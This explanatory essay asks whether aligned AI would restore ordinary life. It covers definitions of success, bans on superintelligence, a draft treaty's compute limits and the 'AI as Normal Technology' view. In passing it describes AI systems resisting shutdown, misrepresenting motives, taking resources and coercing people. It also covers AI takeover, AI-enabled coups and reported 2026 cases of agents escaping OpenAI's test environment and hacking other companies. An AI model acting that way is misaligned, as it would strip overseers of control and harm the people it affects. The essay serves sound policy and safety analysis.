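# Would successful AI alignment bring back normal life or change the world for good?

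## What counts as success, and what counts as normal life

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Most writing about it deals with failure, especially the possibility that someone builds a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task) whose aims differ from its makers'. A smaller literature covers what the world would be like if the danger passed. Some people imagine that life would then go on much as before. Others think that aligned AI would itself end normal life, and they disagree about whether that would be good.

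In *the other side of the tidal wave*, a short LessWrong post, the researcher Katja Grace (2023) took the second view and found it distressing. Grace guessed that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades, but felt worse than that number suggested, because even without extinction it was hard to imagine life not going "kind of off the rails". The losses Grace feared were mostly small and private, such as writing, explaining things to people, friendships in which friends can be useful to each other, and pride in a skill. Grace did not trust that the replacements would be good, or that anything would be reversible.

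Many readers disagreed. One suspected status quo bias, because the post would read much the same with "industrial revolution" in place of "AI", yet most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. Another thought life would stay mostly as it is, since political movements to block superintelligence were gaining strength. A third was excited, and willing to spend centuries working through the problems of very long lives if necessary. The last two both described good outcomes, but these have almost nothing in common. "Success" and "normal life" both need definitions before anyone can say whether one would bring back the other.

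### Five meanings of success

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success in terms of two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems that act against their wishes. Carlsmith has in mind systems that resist shutdown, misrepresent their motives, take resources without permission or coerce people, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. AI systems could leave humans with no power even without conspiring, if many systems with different aims each escaped human control and kept competing with one another.

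"Benefits" means having access to the main good things superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases or ending poverty. If some people could use superintelligent AI to cure cancer and choose not to, Carlsmith still counts the goal as met, because they have access.

Carlsmith calls an outcome with both Safety and Benefits "victory", and an outcome with Safety alone "costly non-failure". Humanity is in something like the second position now. Carlsmith also distinguishes the routes by which people might get to either one:

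- They avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that make and carry out long-range plans.
- They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for a few tasks (mathematics research, say) or under tight restrictions.
- They solve it if they build such agents, keep control and can safely draw on their main abilities.

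Even if people avoid the problem, narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds might still deliver many of the benefits, perhaps more slowly and at greater cost.

So even one author's definition of success covers both a world without superintelligence and a world that relies on it. Other writers use the word even more broadly, and it has at least five meanings in all.

The most modest form of success is that nobody builds superintelligence. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it.

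The second meaning of success is intent alignment, in which someone builds a superintelligence that does what the person or organisation running it wants. Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem is similar, but it is based on what people can safely get out of the AI and doesn't specify the AI's motives.

The third meaning requires good values, either in addition to obedience or instead of it. A value-aligned AI follows a set of values even when no operator has given it orders. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research group Forethought, lists value alignment as a task in addition to control and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction). Carlsmith describes an extreme version, "complete alignment", in which the AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Carlsmith doubts that anyone needs this to get the main benefits.

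A fourth meaning of success is that the period of extreme danger ends. Carlsmith would say that a company with a safe superintelligence had solved the alignment problem even if a rogue system was already loose elsewhere, or a more powerful and less careful rival was pressing ahead. Ending the danger is a separate standard, and Carlsmith finds some ways of meeting it, such as large amounts of top-down control, frightening in themselves.

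The last and most demanding meaning of success is that the long-run future is good. Carlsmith calls this the ultimate goal and concedes that victories on alignment "can still be bad overall". The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* also separates "alignment solved" from "humans better off than today", and judges the second by whether people would on average prefer that world to the world of 2025. Not everyone would judge the future by how humans fare. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system, so the biological one is presumably humanity. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace the species, and a future could meet his condition without containing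 any ordinary life.

A dictatorship could succeed in some of these senses without succeeding in others. Suppose an autocratic government builds the first superintelligence and the system obeys it perfectly. No AI has gone rogue, and some humans can use the system for whatever they like, so this government has solved the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith accepts that a totalitarian regime that puts superintelligence to bad use is compatible with Benefits. The period of extreme danger may also be over if the regime can stop anyone else from building a rival system. Whether the long-run future is good then depends on the character of the ruler and the ruler's successors.

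People who study this case don't consider it far-fetched. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on gut judgments, some of them fed through a simple model, but it is relevant here because it assumes that alignment has worked. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) also distinguishes this threat from an AI takeover, in which misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the superhuman AI and it seizes power for them, so the obedience that would prevent a takeover makes the coup possible.

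### Six features of ordinary life

"Normal life" is no clearer a phrase than "success". Grace's list is a list of pleasures, and other people would write a different one. Six features cover most of what is at issue, and they make it possible to compare one imagined future with another:

- Paid work. Most adults support themselves by doing things that other people need done and will pay for.
- Human political control. People decide what governments do, whether well or badly, and those who rule depend on other people to carry out their decisions.
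- Human bodies and lifespans. People age, very few live past a hundred, and nobody can buy a much better brain.
- A society of humans only. No machine votes, owns property or has a claim to anyone's sympathy. One of the things Grace expected to lose was an easy way of telling what is conscious and what is not. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, and that they could in time become participants in society and even citizens.
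- A bearable pace of change. What a person learns in youth stays useful for decades. A middle-aged reader of Grace's post described learning software when young, seeing those skills become obsolete, and feeling "adrift and rudderless" now that generative AI had sped the process up.
- The freedom to decline or reverse a change. Another reader saw no harm in ignoring TikTok, because anyone who ignores it only misses some fun. The contrast was with peasants of the industrial revolution who trusted that people would always need food, until someone powerful took their fields for a factory.

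These features can change separately. A country could end ageing and keep its parliament, or lose most of its jobs while its people still died at the usual ages. Not all of the features are worth keeping, either. Readers who disagreed with Grace named ageing, illness and "wage slavery" among the things they would be glad to see gone, and a world that had lost two or three of the six features might well be better than this one. The list measures how much has changed, not whether the change is good.

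Several readers answered Grace with the example of chess. Programs have long beaten every human player, and people still enjoy learning the game and getting better at it. That is good evidence that people can still enjoy a skill after machines surpass them at it. But the example is weak evidence about wages or political influence, because hardly anyone depends on chess for either. It therefore doesn't address the main worry of the reader who wrote of needing to be useful, to have political capital and to take part in an economy of similar people.

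### Three things "restore" can mean

Restoring normal life could mean, first, undoing what AI has already changed and returning to some earlier state, such as the world before chatbots. Literally doing this would be hard, and few of the people who say they want life back to normal seem to mean that.

More often they want the old rate of change. People in 2000 lived differently from people in 1900, but most would have called their lives normal because the changes had come slowly enough for institutions and families to adapt to them. By this standard, success restores normal life if the coming decades differ from the present about as much as past decades differed from each other. But the old rate was never constant. A reader of Grace's post argued that the thousand years from 500 to 1500 brought less change than the century after 1900. Some acceleration is therefore part of normal history,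 and the dispute is over how much more would count as a break with it.

The third possibility is that private life stays ordinary while the rest of society changes beyond recognition. People would still raise children, cook, quarrel and play football, while AI systems ran the economy and perhaps the state. A friend of one of Grace's readers proposed something similar, with the AI doing "its thing over there" and humans living basically normal lives, except that death would be a choice and the AI would sometimes help with hard coordination problems. The reader could almost accept this but worried about strange spirals, like those social media had already set off, in which people change quickly and do not change back. *60+ Possible Futures*, a forum catalogue of scenarios, also includes a category for futures in which artificial general intelligence exists, people survive and "things are somewhat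 normal", alongside others in which the survivors are very different humans.

A return to an earlier state would need all six features. Continuity with the old rate of change depends mainly on the pace and on people's ability to say no. Private life might carry on without paid work and even without much human political control, as long as whoever or whatever held power chose to leave it alone. Because these standards differ, two people can agree on every detail of a future and still disagree about whether normal life has returned.

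### The argument that success speeds change up

In *Possible Futures*, the blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) maps ten possible outcomes of AI development. The map first splits on whether people reach superintelligence. If they do, the outcome depends on whether they align it. Aligned futures differ by the kind of alignment and the number of superintelligences, while misaligned ones differ by how deadly the failure is. If people don't reach superintelligence, the outcome depends on whether lesser AI still automates nearly all jobs. The most ordinary outcome, which Borretti calls "the mundane future", is one of those without superintelligence. In it, there are job losses but no mass unemployment, and people move into more managerial roles. The futures without superintelligence also include an international agreement to stop its development.

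The branches where alignment succeeds look very different. If the AI follows an operator, they lead to a world state under one superintelligence, to a concentration of power among a few, or to a standoff among many. If it follows impersonal values, they lead to a "singleton", a single mind with authority over everyone. On this map an unaligned AI that leaves for another star disturbs human life less than most aligned ones. Borretti allows one partial exception, a singleton that acts as a "night watchman" and only prevents the creation of dangerous AI. The map is one person's sketch, without probabilities, and it has no branch for people who build an aligned superintelligence and agree to use it sparingly. Still, there is an argument for expecting the pattern it shows:

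1. Alignment removes a reason not to use powerful AI, namely the fear that it will turn on its users.
2. Once that reason is gone, people and states will use powerful AI widely.
3. Wide use changes work, the distribution of power, and the speed of science.
4. So success in aligning AI speeds change up.

The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Countries stopped routine vaccination, and daily life otherwise carried on. Eradication gave no government or company a new ability, and it took away nothing useful. Superintelligence is different because its danger and its benefits come from the same source. Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence confers and how much easier it makes dangerous technologies to create, whether or not any AI goes rogue. Alignment makes that power safer to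 use but doesn't remove it.

Nielsen also gives the best support for the first premise, arguing that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. But according to *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from the forecasting group AI Futures, AI companies are racing toward superintelligence without a remotely adequate plan for controlling it. If that is right, fear of losing control is not slowing them much, and alignment would remove little restraint on them. That fear may hold back users more. A hospital or an army has good reason not to use an AI that might deceive it for anything important, and proof that the AI was trustworthy would take that reason away.

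The second premise does not follow from alignment. Carlsmith's definition requires only that people could use superintelligence, and Carlsmith notes that regulation can stop an AI from building houses just as it can stop a human builder. The reason to expect wide use is competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to replace people with AI, and that those who resist will eventually lose their positions to those who do not. One of Grace's readers described the same problem among individuals. If everyone agreed to live as before, only without pain, each person would be tempted to ask the AI privately for 20 extra IQ points, which would give them an advantage over neighbours who kept the agreement. Competition makes wide use the likely default but not inevitable, since people do sometimes enforce agreements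 against their own short-term interest, and an aligned AI could help them do so.

The third premise has the most support. Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI that works as intended will gradually corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, even without a malicious actor and even while making most people materially better off. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) finds it implausible that people who are outcompeted by AI as workers will still do well at political strategy and persuasion. Mass unemployment would therefore come with a loss of all influence except what the powerful chose to grant. Grace allows that unemployment could come without extinction if the AI cared about people in the right way. That outcome would be a success by most definitions, but people would have lost both paid work and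 independent political control. Even Carlsmith, who hopes humans will keep trying to understand and shape events with AI as a wise assistant, expects human abilities to become "radically uncompetitive".

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list ten challenges that would arise if AI packed a century of scientific progress into a decade. One is AI takeover. The others include highly destructive technologies, the status of digital minds, the governance of space, and abundance, and none of these would go away even if AI obeyed its operators perfectly.

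The argument treats aligned AI purely as something that speeds up change, and this leaves it open to a serious objection. Carlsmith wants a safe superintelligence mainly because it could help people through the transition, with better governance, better coordination among rivals and wiser decisions about what to do next. People with that help might decide to slow down, and might be better able to keep to that decision. So the conclusion holds as a default, if nobody manages to organise restraint. The argument also largely ignores private life, which need not change as fast as laboratories and ministries do.

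The main accounts of success diverge at different points in this argument. Under a ban on superintelligence, the first premise never applies because there is no aligned superintelligence for anyone to use. Of all the proposals, a ban comes closest to the eradication of smallpox. Some people expect AI to change life no faster than electricity did. They agree that people will use it, but deny that wide use will quickly transform work, power and science. In their account of an accelerated decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept all the premises and specify how fast the change would come. AI Futures also accept the premises, but would have the United States, China and other countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, so that the change comes later and under supervision. People who ask who should govern once AI is aligned accept that power will shift, but disagree about whether humans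 or AI should end up holding it. Kulveit and colleagues accept the premises about use and its effects, and conclude that humans could gradually lose their influence without any AI revolt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the change in work to its limit by imagining a solved world in which no practical task needs a human any more. People who propose postponing irreversible choices accept that much will change, but deny that people have to use their new powers straight away in ways that cause lock-in, a state of society that has become extremely hard to change.

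## Success by never building superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for one outright. Later that month Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Some of the proposals behind these calls would leave much more of today's AI in place than others.

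### What the proposals would forbid

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case for banning superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had happened since. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state. In May AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the systems they already have. They are weaker evidence for the book's central claim, that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because none of these agents came close to taking over.

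MIRI has also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets it out at length, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. The first parties would be the United States and China. They would promise not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone in their territory try. Inspectors cannot measure directly how close a model is to superintelligence, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it:

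- Above 10²² operations, developers must report their code, data and plans, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run.
- Above 10²³ operations, post-training (further training of an existing model) is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, all training is illegal.

The treaty sets these limits so low that nobody could train another GPT-4 by the same methods. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 such models. Such a wide safety margin makes sense if the last steps to superintelligence would be quick, as Bensinger and colleagues expect. They give the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

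People could keep using current AI applications, and researchers could keep developing narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation. Anyone could own chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, without supervision. A cluster of that size would cost roughly $500,000 and equip a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them into monitored facilities.

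A new technical body would track chips from the factory onwards, watch the larger training runs and pause any it considered dangerous. Member states could demand inspections at short notice, and the United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other. The two countries would govern the body jointly, and either could block a decision. As a last resort, the treaty would let members use targeted cyber or military force against a facility developing superintelligence.

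ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators, has a less detailed proposal. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, but doesn't specify who would do the verifying. The group accepts that "many AI systems are benign" and would leave those legal. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries and won the support of more than 100 in the United Kingdom. Signing such a statement commits a lawmaker to much less than voting to admit foreign inspectors would.

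In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. AI that lacks this combination could remain as a tool. Aguirre would enforce this with a hard cap on the computation used to train a model and a limit on the rate of computation used to run it. The second limit matters because a permitted model could still become dangerous if run at enormous speed. States would need strong verification to be sure their rivals were keeping to both limits.

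Aguirre points out that governments have set limits before, on nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These precedents are mixed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and in 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite a broad consensus against it. Limits in both areas still did a lot of good because they served their purpose despite a few breaches. A ban on superintelligence could fail after a single breach if its supporters are right about the danger.

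"Plan S" is AI Futures' label for an indefinite halt to all progress at the frontier of AI, intended to last at least a few years (Larsen, 2026, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*). MIRI's treaty is one version. A more drastic version would also get rid of the hardware. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* suggests that governments reverse about a decade of progress in AI chips under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. Consumers could keep their phones and laptops, which have not improved much recently, and would mainly lose AI itself.

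Dismantling is feasible partly because few companies can make the chips. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the key machines, a 200-ton device. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

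### Life if progress stopped now

Most of these proposals would freeze AI at roughly its present level, which would not restore the world before AI. More than a billion people use it. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the AI of January 2026 was already powerful enough to transform the economy, politics and daily life. Stiennon expects that if people stopped improving the models, these changes would spread over years, as those from smartphones and the internet did. That is plausible because organisations take much longer to change than software does. A hospital that buys a capable model still has to decide who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes.

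Enrolment in US computer science programmes has fallen. The loss of entry-level coding jobs to AI is one plausible reason, though the fall alone does not show the cause. Students also choose degrees for the jobs they expect several years later, so some were probably reacting to AI that does not exist yet. A credible ban on superintelligence might bring those students back, but it would not restore the junior jobs that existing models can already do.

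Trust in pictures has changed too. *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports that US adults correctly identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. A ban on training larger models would leave those image generators in use.

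A ban on new models would not necessarily stop growth in the amount of work AI does, either. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Part of that growth came from more chips, and firms could keep adding chips to run existing models. MIRI's treaty would let chip factories stay open if they accepted monitoring, so the supply of AI labour might keep rising for some time. Dismantling the supply chain would prevent this, and people would have less AI each year as existing chips wore out. It is the only proposal that could bring back something like the world before chatbots.

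A freeze would better restore the old rate of change. Workers would still have to adapt to AI, but its abilities would have stopped improving, so a student could train for a job without guessing what next year's model would do. People would age and die much as they do now. Politicians would still depend on human officials and soldiers, although existing AI could replace some of them. But the hacking abilities of 2026's models would also remain, and governments would have to defend hospitals and power grids against them for as long as anyone kept copies.

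### Why the ceiling has to keep falling

Unlike the eradication of smallpox, a ban on superintelligence would need permanent enforcement, because people would still know how to train AI and would keep finding cheaper ways to do it.

Suppose a treaty sets its ceiling at 10²⁶ operations because a dangerous ability takes that much computation today. If the computation needed for that ability falls threefold a year, then after ten years it will have fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. The treaty's ceiling would have to come down to that level to keep the ability out of reach.

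Until recently, threefold a year was a standard estimate of algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) derived it from the falling price of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar figures for progress in general: Epoch AI's older estimate that the computation needed for training halves every eight months, and a guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

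More recent estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post by Anson Ho, puts the fall at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate. The table applies each rate to the same ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. The last column assumes that one H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed.

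| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall over ten years | Ceiling after ten years | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | about 1,000× | 9.8 × 10²² | about 3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | about 59,000× | 1.7 × 10²¹ | about 20 days |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10 billion× | 10¹⁶ | 10 seconds |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | about 10¹⁷× | 10⁹ | a millionth of a second |
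| MIRI | 60× | about 6 × 10¹⁷× | 1.7 × 10⁸ | less than a millionth of a second |

The bottom two rows cannot be right as ten-year forecasts. A billion operations are too few for even a small language model with a billion parameters to process a single word, let alone learn anything, so rates that high must fall well before the ten years are up. The tenfold row may be unrealistic too, but if it held for even five years, the ceiling would have to fall to 10²¹.

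A ban might slow improvements in efficiency. Ho argues that some of these improvements appear only when developers train on a larger scale. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small experiment, and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. If developers could no longer scale up, they would lose some of these gains. But Ho thinks most of the progress comes from better data, including text that stronger models write for weaker ones to learn from. A freeze would leave the stronger models in place, and small laboratories could keep training their own models on text from them.

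MIRI's treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. Members could not allow work on methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for superintelligence, and the technical body could lower the ceilings as methods improved. In an emergency, its head could lower them for up to thirty days without the governing council's approval. The body could also test new models in secret to check whether the ceilings were still low enough. This work would require a permanent staff who understand the most advanced AI, and governments would have to keep paying and obeying them long after the crisis that prompted the treaty.

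### Monitoring

Critics say that nobody could enforce such rules without an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends AI Futures' plan for a slower route to superintelligence, which also depends on tracking chips. The United States and China could each see where the other's chips are, so neither would have to trust the other's word. Alexander also retells a story about a Washington insider who was infuriated that people in Silicon Valley answered ordinary proposals for regulation with warnings of world dictatorship.

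Alexander's side has the better argument about the chips themselves. An H100 costs around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre, so inspectors could track these chips without knowing what anyone does on a laptop. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their online supplement that tracking such specialised hardware would affect little else.

The reply works less well for research. The treaty would bar scientists from doing or sharing certain work on training methods and chip design. As a precedent, MIRI cites the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. Only a small share of the population does the restricted AI research, but governments would have to find out what those people were thinking about and telling each other, which is much closer to what the critics fear.

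Monitoring would also become more intrusive as the ceiling fell. MIRI chose its limits to exempt most household computers, and it says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. At a threefold rate, a good home computer could reach the lowered ceiling within a few months. Governments would then have to inspect homes, accept more risk, or stop the spread of the methods that made small computers dangerous. Dismantling the chip supply chain would postpone that choice, but it would also make any hidden stock of chips more valuable, because the owner would have fewer rivals.

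### Lost cures and growth

Amodei objects more broadly, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Lifland, a researcher at AI Futures, doubts the last point. Lifland thinks that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international deal. Such a deal would also answer the worry about authoritarian states, provided that China agrees to it and keeps to it.

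Some supporters of restraint still want the benefits of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks first. This is a good argument for delay but not for a permanent ban, because a ban would prevent that abundance too.

The other reply is that people can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* argues for building many other forms of AI, along with the institutions to manage them. MIRI's treaty would let the technical body authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes. How much of the medical benefit this would preserve depends on the disease. A narrow system can search for a molecule that binds to a known target. It is less clear that a narrow system could work out why people age, and a general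 scientific mind might be most valuable on that kind of problem.

About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay in building superintelligence would span about 600 million deaths, equal to about 7% of the people now alive. Even on the very generous assumption that an aligned superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, and counting only the lives of people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about seven percentage points. Katja Grace put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20% in 2023. On that estimate, ten years of safety research would have to remove between roughly a third and three quarters of the risk to justify the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is the likely result, so on their view even modest progress would be enough. The case for delay is stronger if the benefits would arrive slowly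 or reach only some people.

The same calculation is much less favourable to a permanent ban. Everyone now alive would eventually die without the possible cures, so the calculation would justify the ban only if the risk were very high and no amount of research could reduce it. Some people would support the ban anyway, because they value a human-run world for its own sake or give weight to future generations.

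### A destination or a delay

Sanders's bill would make the ban permanent. Many other supporters want one that ends when certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Aguirre, calls for a prohibition until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories. They could all sign because the condition leaves open how long the ban would last, so someone who thinks the technology can never be safe can read it as permanent.

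MIRI describes its treaty as a way to gain "breathing room", partly for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. Members would review the treaty every three years and could leave with twelve months' notice, but a departing state would have to help the others ensure it could not pursue superintelligence. Aguirre proposes not replacing humanity with machines "at least for a while". Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, hopes for a pause of decades, in which people either develop the technologies needed to restart safely or "fortify" the pause so it can last indefinitely.

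Some people fear that a temporary ban would become permanent by inertia. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely because later generations won't forget about superintelligence if it is as good as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The comparison is fair for a halt of a few decades. A longer halt could create companies, agencies and political movements with an interest in keeping it, much as the present race has created interests in continuing. A society could then repeatedly put off deciding whether to build superintelligence without ever choosing to give it up.

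Life during a delay would also depend on the condition for ending it. Larsen's possible conditions for Plan S include progress in alignment and working lie detectors, which would leave most people's private lives unchanged. Larsen also lists enhanced human intelligence and human uploads, meaning the transfer of human minds to computers. If governments waited for either of the last two, ordinary human bodies and minds could stop being the norm before anyone built a superintelligence.

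## AI that changes life no faster than electricity did

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the pace of change to stay bearable without a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they argue that AI will change society profoundly but over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, and that putting a technology to use takes much longer than inventing it. They do not base this forecast on any limit to what AI systems will be able to do.

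### From invention to reorganised institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, illustrates them with software:

- Invention. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
- Product. A company turns the method into something people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in.
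- Early adoption. Individuals learn to use the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
- Adaptation. Organisations, markets and laws change to suit the technology. In Narayanan's example, software becomes extremely personalised.

Turning an AI method into a product is slow largely because the product has to be reliable. Suppose an AI model processes nine invoices in ten correctly. Unless a clerk can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong, the clerk has to check them all and the firm saves little. A 2026 paper that Kapoor and Narayanan helped write suggests that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

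Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to learn from real use, and can only do so slowly. Prospect magazine's account of the essay cites self-driving cars and software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients as examples. The sepsis software looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases.

Users then need time to find out what a product is good for. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI added them. Among American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are now old, and use of the thinking models rose quickly once GPT-5 began choosing between models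 automatically. Part of that delay therefore came from poor product design that one release fixed.

Adaptation usually takes longest. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gave the example of electric power. Manufacturers had laid out their factories around a large central engine that drove all the machinery through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the plant. Some institutions never make such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from not modernising is obvious.

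Better AI would not by itself rewrite a liability law or rebuild a factory. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would not lead to superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, sees self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

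The argument that AI will change life no faster than electricity did is strongest where one slow institution has to approve a change, as in air traffic control, and weaker where a newcomer can start from scratch. A new accounting firm, for example, has no old workflow to rebuild or senior partners to persuade. In such fields, the pace of change depends on how quickly customers and regulators let new firms replace old ones.

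### Success without a moment of victory

In Narayanan and Kapoor's version of success, courts, regulators, professional bodies and firms keep dealing with AI's harms as they appear, and this work never ends. No single event decides the outcome, whereas supporters of a ban think success depends on preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and respond to harms that nobody foresaw. They favour it because the social effects of a technology are so hard to predict. Hardly anyone expected chatbots' flattery to feed some users' delusions, and the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not materialised by September 2025.

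Many of the necessary safeguards already exist. A doctor who relied blindly on a chatbot, for example, would face malpractice law, a professional code and medical device regulation. The essay opposes confining AI to a few trusted hands, partly because such limits are hard to enforce and partly because a society that depends on them has a single point of failure. Both objections would apply to MIRI's treaty.

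Success also doesn't require AI with good values. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that people can control AI without aligning it, that this needs no scientific breakthrough, and that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The events of 2026 count against the last claim, because AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked other companies, and OpenAI has far more expertise in containing AI than most of its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that careless isolation is an ordinary engineering failure with ordinary fixes. But resilience then depends on competing firms applying those fixes before a worse failure.

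The word "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor say the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", and they describe their forecasts for jobs as more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject. They expect people's paid work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI systems. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. That growth is hard to notice in any one year, but it has multiplied incomes roughly twentyfold, and sustaining it took electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers. If this pattern continued, life would keep changing at the old rate, and the present way of life would not last.

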